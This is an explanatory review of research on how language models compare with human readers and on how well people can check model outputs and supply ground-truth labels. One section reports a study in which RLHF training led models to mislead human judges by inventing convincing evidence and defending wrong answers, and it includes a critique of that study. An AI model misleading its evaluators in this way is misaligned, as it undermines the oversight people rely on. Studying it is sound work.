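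MSGS tests which rule a model infers when two rules fit its training examples. The model learns to classify sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule, such as whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, and a superficial one, such as whether it contains a particular word. It then classifies new sentences for which the two rules give different labels. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one. ELC-BERT followed the grammatical rule more consistently than Llama 2. But Wilcox and colleagues note that people have not taken this test, so nobody knows whether ELC-BERT's score of 0.47 is humanlike.

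ELC-BERT clearly does not learn the way people do. It learns to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas a reader has not yet seen what comes next. It also went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, a total of at least 45 billion words. With only 20 passes, its scores dropped slightly, to the level of the other top entries. Heavy repetition therefore accounts for little of its success, but even 20 passes amount to 2 billion words.

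### Are these models also more like people?

In 2025, BabyLM limited training to about ten passes over the data and began to score human-likeness separately. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the new tests, which compare a model's surprisal with people's reading times, the forms of made-up words it prefers with those people prefer, and the order in which it learns words with the order in which children do. The table shows the winners of each award in the two main tracks.

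| Training text | Model | Award | Human-likeness | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | CLASS-IT | Human-likeness | 20.4 | 52.9 |
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | Language tasks | 12.6 | 58.4 |
| 10 million words | MoEP | Human-likeness | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Language tasks | 8.4 | 58.3 |

Winning the award for one score did not bring a high score on the other, but across all the models the two scores were positively correlated in every track except the one with 10 million words. One of the organizers' own models, a version of the previous year's winner, beat the two 100-million-word winners on both scores (26.5 and 60.2).

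The difference between answering correctly and matching people is clearer in the results during training. Every model's BLiMP score rose as it processed more words, but its match to reading times was not strongly related to the amount of text. This is somewhat surprising, because Pythia's fit rose until about two billion tokens and these models processed at most a billion words. The discrepancy might come from the repeated text or from the simpler measure of fit, a correlation between surprisal and reading time. For made-up verbs, the match with people's choices stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise.

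The human-likeness average is fragile, however. MoEP did particularly well on the test of word-learning order. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that, for a different set of 2025 models, the score on this test was based on only one to five words and was either zero or strongly negative. A large gap in scores on this test may therefore mean little.

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 contest added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. BabyLM kept the limit of ten passes over the training data but now lets entrants use images and feedback from a teacher model. In the English tracks, the human-likeness tests now cover reading times and the order in which words are learned, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

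Small models again learned a good deal of grammar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores in early May on tests like BLiMP were 80.75% in English, 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese. In *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a model with only 12 million parameters scored 71.19% on BLiMP after training on the 10-million-word track's text. The contest's standard GPT-2, which is ten times larger, scored 65.23%.

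Better prediction did not always come with more humanlike behavior. One model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) beat the standard GPT-2 on seven of nine benchmarks, but the order in which it learned words had no reliable relationship with children's. GPT-2's order was significantly related to children's, but in the wrong direction. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a model trained on 10 million words got 69.64% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP but scored only 0.17 for its match to eye-tracking data and 0.00 for self-paced reading. Grammar scores and fit to human reading data can also improve together. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, a modified version of the smaller model gained 1.9 points on BLiMP, and its reading score rose from 6.56 to 7.12.

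A Chinese contest that limited training data to 102 million words measured how well models predicted brain activity recorded in brain images. For *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of different designs, each with about 14 million parameters. BERT was best at both language understanding and predicting brain activity. Mamba came second at understanding but last at predicting brain activity, while T5 came last at understanding and second on brain activity. Among the 18 ranked entries, however, the three with the lowest brain scores were also among the weakest at understanding. Qwen3, trained on a much larger corpus, scored less than one point above the best entries on brain activity. The brain scores are computed from the models' vectors, so they do not directly test which words the models expect.

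The contests compare models that differ in many ways at once. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) is better controlled. Thamma and Heilbron used BabyLM's 10-million-word corpus and later extended the analysis to 100 million words. Their result shows that even with a human amount of text, making one part of a model more humanlike can make its expectations less humanlike.

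Another approach is to limit the knowledge in a model's training text without limiting the amount of text. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 88 billion tokens of text filtered to exclude concepts, facts and vocabulary that American schools teach after fifth grade. Larger models and further training improved performance on material taught through fifth grade, but helped little with more advanced material. The corpus is still hundreds of times larger than what a child hears, but each filtered model can be compared with a model of the same design trained on the same number of tokens of unfiltered text. If missing knowledge explains why strong models fit reading times poorly, the filtered models should fit adults' reading times better than the unfiltered ones on passages about facts that few adults know.

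### Tuning a model on reading times

Researchers can also train a model to match readers directly. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, did this with the three smaller GPT-2 models and gaze durations from the Dundee, Provo and ZuCo corpora. At each step, the model calculates surprisal for a batch of words. A regression then finds the weights for surprisal, word length and word frequency that best predict the gaze durations. An algorithm adjusts the language model's own parameters so that the remaining error shrinks. Training maximizes

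objective = −(mean squared error of the best regression) − λ × D(original model ‖ tuned model)

The second term penalizes predictions that move away from the original model's. In the main experiments, λ was zero, so there was no penalty.

The table shows the gain in log-likelihood per word, multiplied by 100, before tuning and at its highest point during tuning. In each case, the researchers tuned the model on one part of a corpus and tested it on another.

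| Model | Dundee, before | Dundee, highest | ZuCo, before | ZuCo, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 2.26 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.37 | 1.94 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 2.12 |

After tuning, GPT-2 Large fitted both corpora better than the original GPT-2 Small did. Across all combinations of models and corpora, the improvement ranged from 2% to 81%. The smallest improvements may be noise, because Kiegeland and colleagues checked the fit every 50 steps and reported the highest value on the test data.

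The improvement often carried over to other texts. Tuning on only about 1,100 words from Provo improved the fit to Dundee by 23% to 30%. So little text is unlikely to teach a model which facts readers know, so tuning more likely changed something general, such as how the model spreads probability between common and rare words.

As the fit improved, perplexity generally rose, and the tuned models did slightly worse on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a short narrative. The penalty limited the rise in perplexity but also the gain in fit. With λ at 500, GPT-2 Large's improvement on Dundee fell from 55% to 28%.

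Kiegeland and colleagues see their experiment as the reverse of the usual one, in which improving a model's predictions worsened its fit to readers. They improved the fit and found that prediction got worse. However, training on any goal other than prediction can make prediction worse, so the rise in perplexity does not prove that a model must predict text badly to match readers.

### Making predictions less certain

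Temperature scaling changes a trained model's probabilities without changing its parameters. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P_T(word) = P(word)^(1/T) / Σ P(w)^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the model less certain. In the invented example of Elvis's birthplace, model C gave Tupelo, Memphis and Nashville probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.684, 0.191 and 0.125. This lowers the model's divergence from readers from 1.085 to 0.253 bits, but raises its cross-entropy on the text from 0.557 to 0.750 bits.

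Oh and Linzen report that this method improved the fit to reading times in a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who ask in their title whether it does so for the "right reasons". Oh and Linzen's explanation is that people expect a range of words with suitable meanings, while models concentrate on the exact word. The formula suggests other possible reasons. Taking its negative logarithm gives

new surprisal = old surprisal / T + log₂ Σ P(w)^(1/T)

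The last term is the same for every word that could follow a given context, so within one context, temperature only stretches and shifts surprisal, which a regression can do anyway. Temperature can improve the fit only by changing how surprisal compares across contexts. The last term is larger when the model is less certain what comes next, so the fit might improve because readers slow down in uncertain contexts.

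How a model splits words into tokens could also matter. If researchers apply the temperature to each token, a word made of several tokens gets the extra term several times. Such words tend to be long or rare, and people read them slowly for other reasons.

Raising the temperature also makes unlikely words more likely regardless of their meaning. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", it raises the probability of other cities, but also of unsuitable words. Oh and Linzen propose training models to predict a word's vector instead of the exact word, which would give partial credit for similar words such as other cities. Like limits on context, this might make models predict less sharply, but experiments would need to test whether it makes them predict more like readers.

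### A similar pattern in vision

Image-recognition networks may have diverged from people in a similar way. Oh and Linzen point to a 2023 paper by Linsley and colleagues, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*. The inferotemporal cortex helps the brain recognize objects. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues argued more broadly that better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology.

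These papers make it less likely that the divergence is specific to reading times or to next-word prediction. But Linsley led both, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one. Oh and Linzen call the parallel partial. The N400 results are one reason for caution, because stronger language models fit that brain response better.

### Reading times, reasoning and values

A poor fit to reading times is weak evidence about how a model reasons or what it values. Surprisal does not show whether a model would endorse a sentence. A model that predicts a villain's dialogue well has to give threats a high probability, even if it would refuse to threaten anyone.

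A good fit to reading times is equally weak evidence that a model thinks like a person. Pythia models fit reading times best before they had made most of their progress in writing coherent text. Tuning GPT-2 on gaze durations improved its fit to reading times but made it slightly worse at following a story. Instruction tuning often weakens the fit between a model's surprisal and reading times, but this does not show that its answers have become less acceptable to people.

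The reading results count against the assumption that a model trained on enough human text will become humanlike in every respect. To find out whether reasoning diverges as well, researchers could test increasingly strong models on problems where people make characteristic mistakes, and score how often the models answer correctly separately from how often they make the same mistakes. For values, they would need to compare the models' judgments and choices with those of different groups of people, since people disagree about values far more than about grammar.

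## What does the gap mean for people who check model outputs?

People often miss a model's mistakes, and they are poor at predicting which tasks it will fail. It is much less clear that this happens because models expect different words than readers do. Reading-time studies measure how long people spend on text that other people wrote, and they don't test whether readers catch a model's mistakes. People can also check an answer without sharing the model's expectations, for example by running a program or looking up a source, although such checks have had mixed results.

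### Checking only the surprising answers

The argument that the gap makes checking harder is that models expect different words than people do, so their successes and errors may fall where people do not look, and people who check the outputs will miss more errors. It assumes, as Kandul (2023) states directly, that people can control an AI effectively only if they can foresee its output well enough to detect and prevent mistakes.

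Reading studies support the first step, at least for older models, but the second step does not follow from the first. In the invented example about Elvis's birthplace, the strongest model's expectations differed from readers' because the model was right. The wrong answer, "Memphis", would have surprised readers no more than the right one.

Surprise is useful for checking to the extent that it predicts error. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 answers, finds 200 surprising and checks only those, catching every error among them. The error rates below are invented.

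| | Error rate, surprising answers | Error rate, other answers | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 5% | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 5% | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Model 3 | 2% | 7% | 4 | 56 | 93% |

For model 1, the reviewer misses (800 × 0.05) / (200 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.05), or 40%, of the errors. Model 2 makes fewer errors, but the reviewer still misses 40, which is now two thirds of the total. Model 3 makes as many errors as model 2, mostly in answers that look normal. A reviewer who picked 200 answers at random would miss 80% of the errors on average, so looking for surprises works better than picking at random for the first two models and worse for the third. Reading times cannot show which case is closest to reality.

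People seem to treat surprise as a warning. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), users lost more trust when an uninformative answer was less similar to what they expected, even though it was no less informative than other uninformative answers.

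### Guessing what a model can do

Before people see a model's answers, they also decide which ones to check, by guessing which tasks the model can handle. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make these guesses. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects from arithmetic to law.

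For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model did on one question did not change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. When their estimates did change, the change could mislead them. For example, after seeing a Llama 2 model work out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

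In theory, such mistakes can make a better model perform worse when people use it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler, single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones too, and get wrong answers. A user of the first model would never have asked it those questions.

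To compare real models, they trained a small language model, BERT, to predict how people would revise their estimates. They then scored eight models by how well people's estimated confidence, b, matched whether the model was right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0):

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

They rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers, as a cautious user would. An α of 1 represents someone who uses a model whenever its chance of being right seems at least 50%, and an α of 99 represents someone who requires at least 99%.

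| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of all eight models when wrong answers carried 50% of the weight and worst when they carried 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the difference at 99% is very small. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score is roughly 1 minus people's average confidence in them. That confidence is about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The bigger problem is that people would have given every model's wrong answers a better-than-even chance of being right. These estimates are for people who had seen only one earlier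 answer, and longer experience might help.

Experience with an AI may not correct people's expectations enough. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Based on their laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this is because people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for an AI. People therefore tend to see an AI as generally incompetent if it fails an easy task and generally capable if it solves a hard one. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than an AI's.

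### Do errors fall on tasks that look hard?

It would make sense to check model outputs more carefully on tasks that people find hard if those were the tasks where models mostly failed. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether they are in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), using 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people that participants expected to get it wrong.

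Models got more questions wrong as the expected difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty was informative. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a model could be trusted completely. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the same sum is written "3913 + 92 =".

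Newer models were also much less likely to decline to answer, and gave plausible wrong answers instead. A reviewer notices a refusal immediately but has to check an answer to find out that it's wrong.

Those models are now several generations old, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples do not show how common the failures are.

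*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on current models. It tested 18 of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 tasks that most people can do, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their chance of getting all four variants right on four attempts each was between 80.5% and 92.4%.

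Across 19 kinds of task, the models tended to be more accurate where people were less accurate (the rank correlation was −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the hardest tasks for the models, but people found them among the easiest. The design may exaggerate this reversal, because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail and discarded those that every model in their trial panel answered correctly.

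This result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues'. When questions range as widely as from one-digit to 100-digit sums, those that are harder for people are also harder for models. But among tasks that nearly everyone can do, human difficulty is a poor predictor of where a model will fail. The models in Kelly and colleagues' study were right 89% of the time on questions that all four human testers solved, and 93% of the time on those that only three solved.

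Few of these errors seem to come from unusual word expectations. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Another 8% are closer to the memorization problem, because the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. People make this mistake too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four human testers named a real treaty. A hurried reviewer could easily miss such an error.

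Testing a model on a few similar tasks gives only limited reassurance. When one of the twelve best models failed on any variant in a group of four, it usually failed on just one and solved the other three every time. Someone who had tried only those three would have had little reason to expect a failure on the fourth.

Experts may be better at judging when a model is likely to be right in their own field. *SciPredict* (2026) asks models to predict the results of scientific experiments. Models were more accurate on the questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, and the experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

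### Trusting an answer after reading it

A reviewer who looks at every answer still has to decide which ones to believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the probability the model gave its answer. Participants could not see the model's probability.

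One way to score such ratings is to measure how often a random correct answer is rated higher than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Questions | Model's own probability | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia answers | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were wrong, but people could not get it from the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

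Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". They then selected only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's probability. In this selection, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

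This remedy needs a reliable measure of confidence, and current models' stated confidence is often unreliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence models gave their correct and incorrect answers. On the narrow task of working out an author's age, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that stated confidence did not usefully indicate correctness for five of six current models. Results on programming are better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 coding tasks, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

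People keep relying on AI advice even when it is consistently bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they had not been confident in their own answer. This rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when participants were very confident and received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful. In the final trials without feedback, models changed the minds of 89% of people with low confidence and 44% of those with high confidence. Participants adjusted differently to unhelpful human advisers and trusted them less overall, so a general willingness to take advice does not fully explain these results.

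Other results show that people's trust in AI has limits. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, reports an experiment with 577 people in which those who saw an AI make more errors used it less. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5, and in the AI's at 3.41. But people may not know how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did when given the task. People are least likely to check the AI's work on easy tasks like this.

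### When training rewards approval

Companies train chatbots further on human ratings, which often makes the chatbots' surprisal match human reading times less closely. A more direct danger for reviewers is that a model might learn to produce answers that look right even when they are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a stand-in for human approval.

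In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

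| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of ratings for this kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the programs became harder to read.

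ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises serious doubts about the cause. It reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When the training was repeated with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

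The critique fully covers only one of the three settings and does not repeat the human study. The judges' mistakes were real, so Wen and colleagues still show that people under time pressure accept many well-argued wrong answers. But their experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers, because developers would normally let a model see the text it is asked about.

### Tests, sources and AI assistance

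None of these studies measured how well the models fitted reading times, so they do not show that a more humanlike model would be easier to check. Reviewers may not need a humanlike model, because a program passes or fails a test whatever they expected. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to find the argument intuitive. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

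Tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover. Wen and colleagues' judges could write and run their own tests, but they usually tried only a few simple cases, while the full set averaged 34 tests per problem. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test a judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. Checking against a source can also miss errors. Searching the passage would reveal an invented quotation but not a real one taken out of context. Catching the latter requires reading the passage, and most people need far longer than three minutes to read 5,000 tokens.

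AI systems can help people check model outputs, but they also make mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but also described problems that did not exist. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), one such system, CriticGPT, improved people's performance, but people using it did no better than it did alone.

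Debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides, is another form of help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), though they were still wrong more than two times in five. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase that was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0), although the paper reports it as a benefit that carried over. When AI models were the judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 in one setting and seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4.

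Assistance may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2025) compares four oversight games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. For the same difference in ability between overseer and AI, debate worked best, but overseers succeeded less often in all four games as the AI they oversaw grew stronger.

An AI checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the person and from the model that wrote the answer. But different models often fail on the same problems. In one group of four spatial puzzles from Kelly and colleagues' study, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

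In the invented example, the reviewer missed 40 of model 2's 60 errors, all among the 800 answers that did not look surprising. Suppose an AI checker reads those 800 answers, flags half of the errors, and wrongly flags 5% of the 760 correct answers. The reviewer then has 58 more answers to check and misses 20 errors, or 33% of the total. If the checker shares most of model 2's blind spots and flags only a tenth of the errors, the reviewer has 42 more answers to check and still misses 36 errors, or 60%.

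## Are human judgments still the right ground truth?

Human judgments are still the right ground truth when the question is about people, such as how long they look at a word or which answer they prefer. They are less reliable when they stand in for a fact, because a model can be right where the people who labelled the data were wrong. Some evaluations mix facts with preferences, so a low score could mean either that the model judges badly or that its priorities differ from the graders'.

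### Three uses of human judgments

Reading studies investigate how people respond to text. If readers slow down at "Tupelo" in a sentence about Elvis, a model that expected the word doesn't show that they made a mistake, because a reading time can't be right or wrong. Researchers can still measure the response badly, for example by collecting too few answers in a cloze study to tell unlikely words apart. But that problem does not get worse as models get better at predicting text.

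A test of correctness uses human labels as a substitute for facts. For example, someone labels a photograph "wolf" or marks an answer correct. The facts don't depend on the labels, so a sufficiently accurate model can reveal labeling mistakes.

People's judgments partly settle questions about what they prefer. In April 2026 Anthropic described its model Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful". A spokesperson explained in Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) that its outputs were closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great work. By that definition, practitioners' opinions decide whether the claim is true. But preferences can rest on mistaken beliefs. Judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted persuasive but wrong answers about a passage of text, and their taste has no bearing on whether those answers were correct.

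Models that outperform people therefore give a direct reason to doubt human labels only where those labels stand in for facts. Even then, the models must be more accurate than people on the labelled task itself. Predicting the next word of a web page better than people do, for example, does not establish that a model is better at recognizing wolves.

### When agreement ranks the worse model first

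Suppose, in an invented example, that a test consists of yes-or-no questions and that the human labels are correct 90% of the time. A model is correct with probability a, and its errors are independent of the labellers' errors. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8 × a

| Model | Correct answers | Agreement with the labels |
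|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| 95% accurate, independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the labels | 90% | 100% |

The model that copies the labels is the least accurate of the three but gets a perfect agreement score. A researcher who used agreement to choose a model would therefore pick it over the 95% accurate one.

Independent mistakes in the labels would not cause this by themselves, because in the formula agreement rises whenever accuracy rises. Such mistakes only bring the scores closer together. The ranking reverses when a model shares the labellers' errors, which is a realistic worry for models that learned from human text and human ratings.

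A model can also agree with labels for reasons unrelated to the question. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of items from visual design, branding, books and technology, with one item in each pair judged better by experts. Before Wu and colleagues randomized the positions, about 92% of the better items were on the same side. A model that always chose that side would have matched as many of the labels, regardless of what the items were.

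### Wrong labels and real disagreement

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, then asked crowd workers to check them. The workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. By this count, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and at least 6% were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

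They also found cases of the copying problem. On the mislabelled images, larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the original mistake, presumably because the training labels contained similar mistakes. If the test set had contained somewhat more of these images, with corrected labels, a small network would have outscored a larger one that beat it on the original test.

Tests for language models have similar problems. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and estimated that about 6.5% of the exam's questions contain errors, including unclear wording and wrong answer keys. Scores of models above 90% can differ by less than that.

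Expert labels can be worse. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. It found published evidence against about 29% of the answers. The exam's team later had experts review these subjects and estimated that about 18% of the answers were disputed. The gap shows how hard it can be to tell which labels are wrong.

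Annotators can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Suppose ten people read "A man is sitting on a sofa with a laptop" and have to say whether he is probably at home. Six say yes and four say there is no way to tell. If a dataset keeps only the majority answer, a model that agrees with the four counts as wrong. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that researchers should treat such variation as information when they collect data, train models and evaluate them.

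To use this information, they have to separate it from error. To do this in *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label they gave and later judge whether all the labels and explanations made sense, including their own. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, but if they stood by it, the disagreement was probably real. The method takes much more work than a single round of labeling, and it cannot catch a mistake if the annotator still believes the label is right.

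### Models in place of participants

Some researchers want to replace human participants with models, which are cheaper and whose responses aren't affected by fatigue. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents the best-known attempt, Centaur. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people excluded from its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

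Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating the person. If a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times, Centaur is given the first 50 real choices when it predicts choice 51, and those choices already reveal the person's habits. To simulate a participant, it has to produce all 100 choices itself, so an early departure from human behaviour affects every choice after it. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) confirmed that Centaur predicts well, but found that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from people's.

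Liu and Ding (2025) questioned whether Centaur uses its instructions at all. They replaced a task's description with an instruction to pick one particular option, and Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. A person who understood the new instruction would have picked that option every time. Centaur may rely largely on patterns in the earlier choices, which would explain how it predicts so well without doing the task as people do.

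Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's simulated survey answers about political groups came close to the American average but varied too little from one simulated person to the next. A study that used such answers to measure disagreement would underestimate it.

Simulated participants can still help researchers test a questionnaire or choose between designs before recruiting people. They cannot replace people in studies of how humans respond, because the only way to check a simulation of a new experiment is to run the experiment on people. Reading research gives another reason for caution, since a more capable model can predict people's reading times less well than a smaller one.

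### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

Sometimes human judgments are the only ground truth available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Nobody can look up which proposal is better, so the paper uses experienced researchers' preferences as the ground truth.

A version of Anthropic's Claude wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal.

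At first, the paired researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of researchers outside their pair only 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, but still near chance for the rest. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other, and limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimated that other researchers agreed with 77% of the labels.

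The best model was Anthropic's Fable 5, which matched 60% of the labels. The other 18 scored between 41% and 59%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

### Do the models have poor judgment?

The obvious interpretation is that models are bad at judging research, and other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, and says it struggles to work out what users want. That is a commentator's impression, but such a weakness could plausibly lower a TASTE score.

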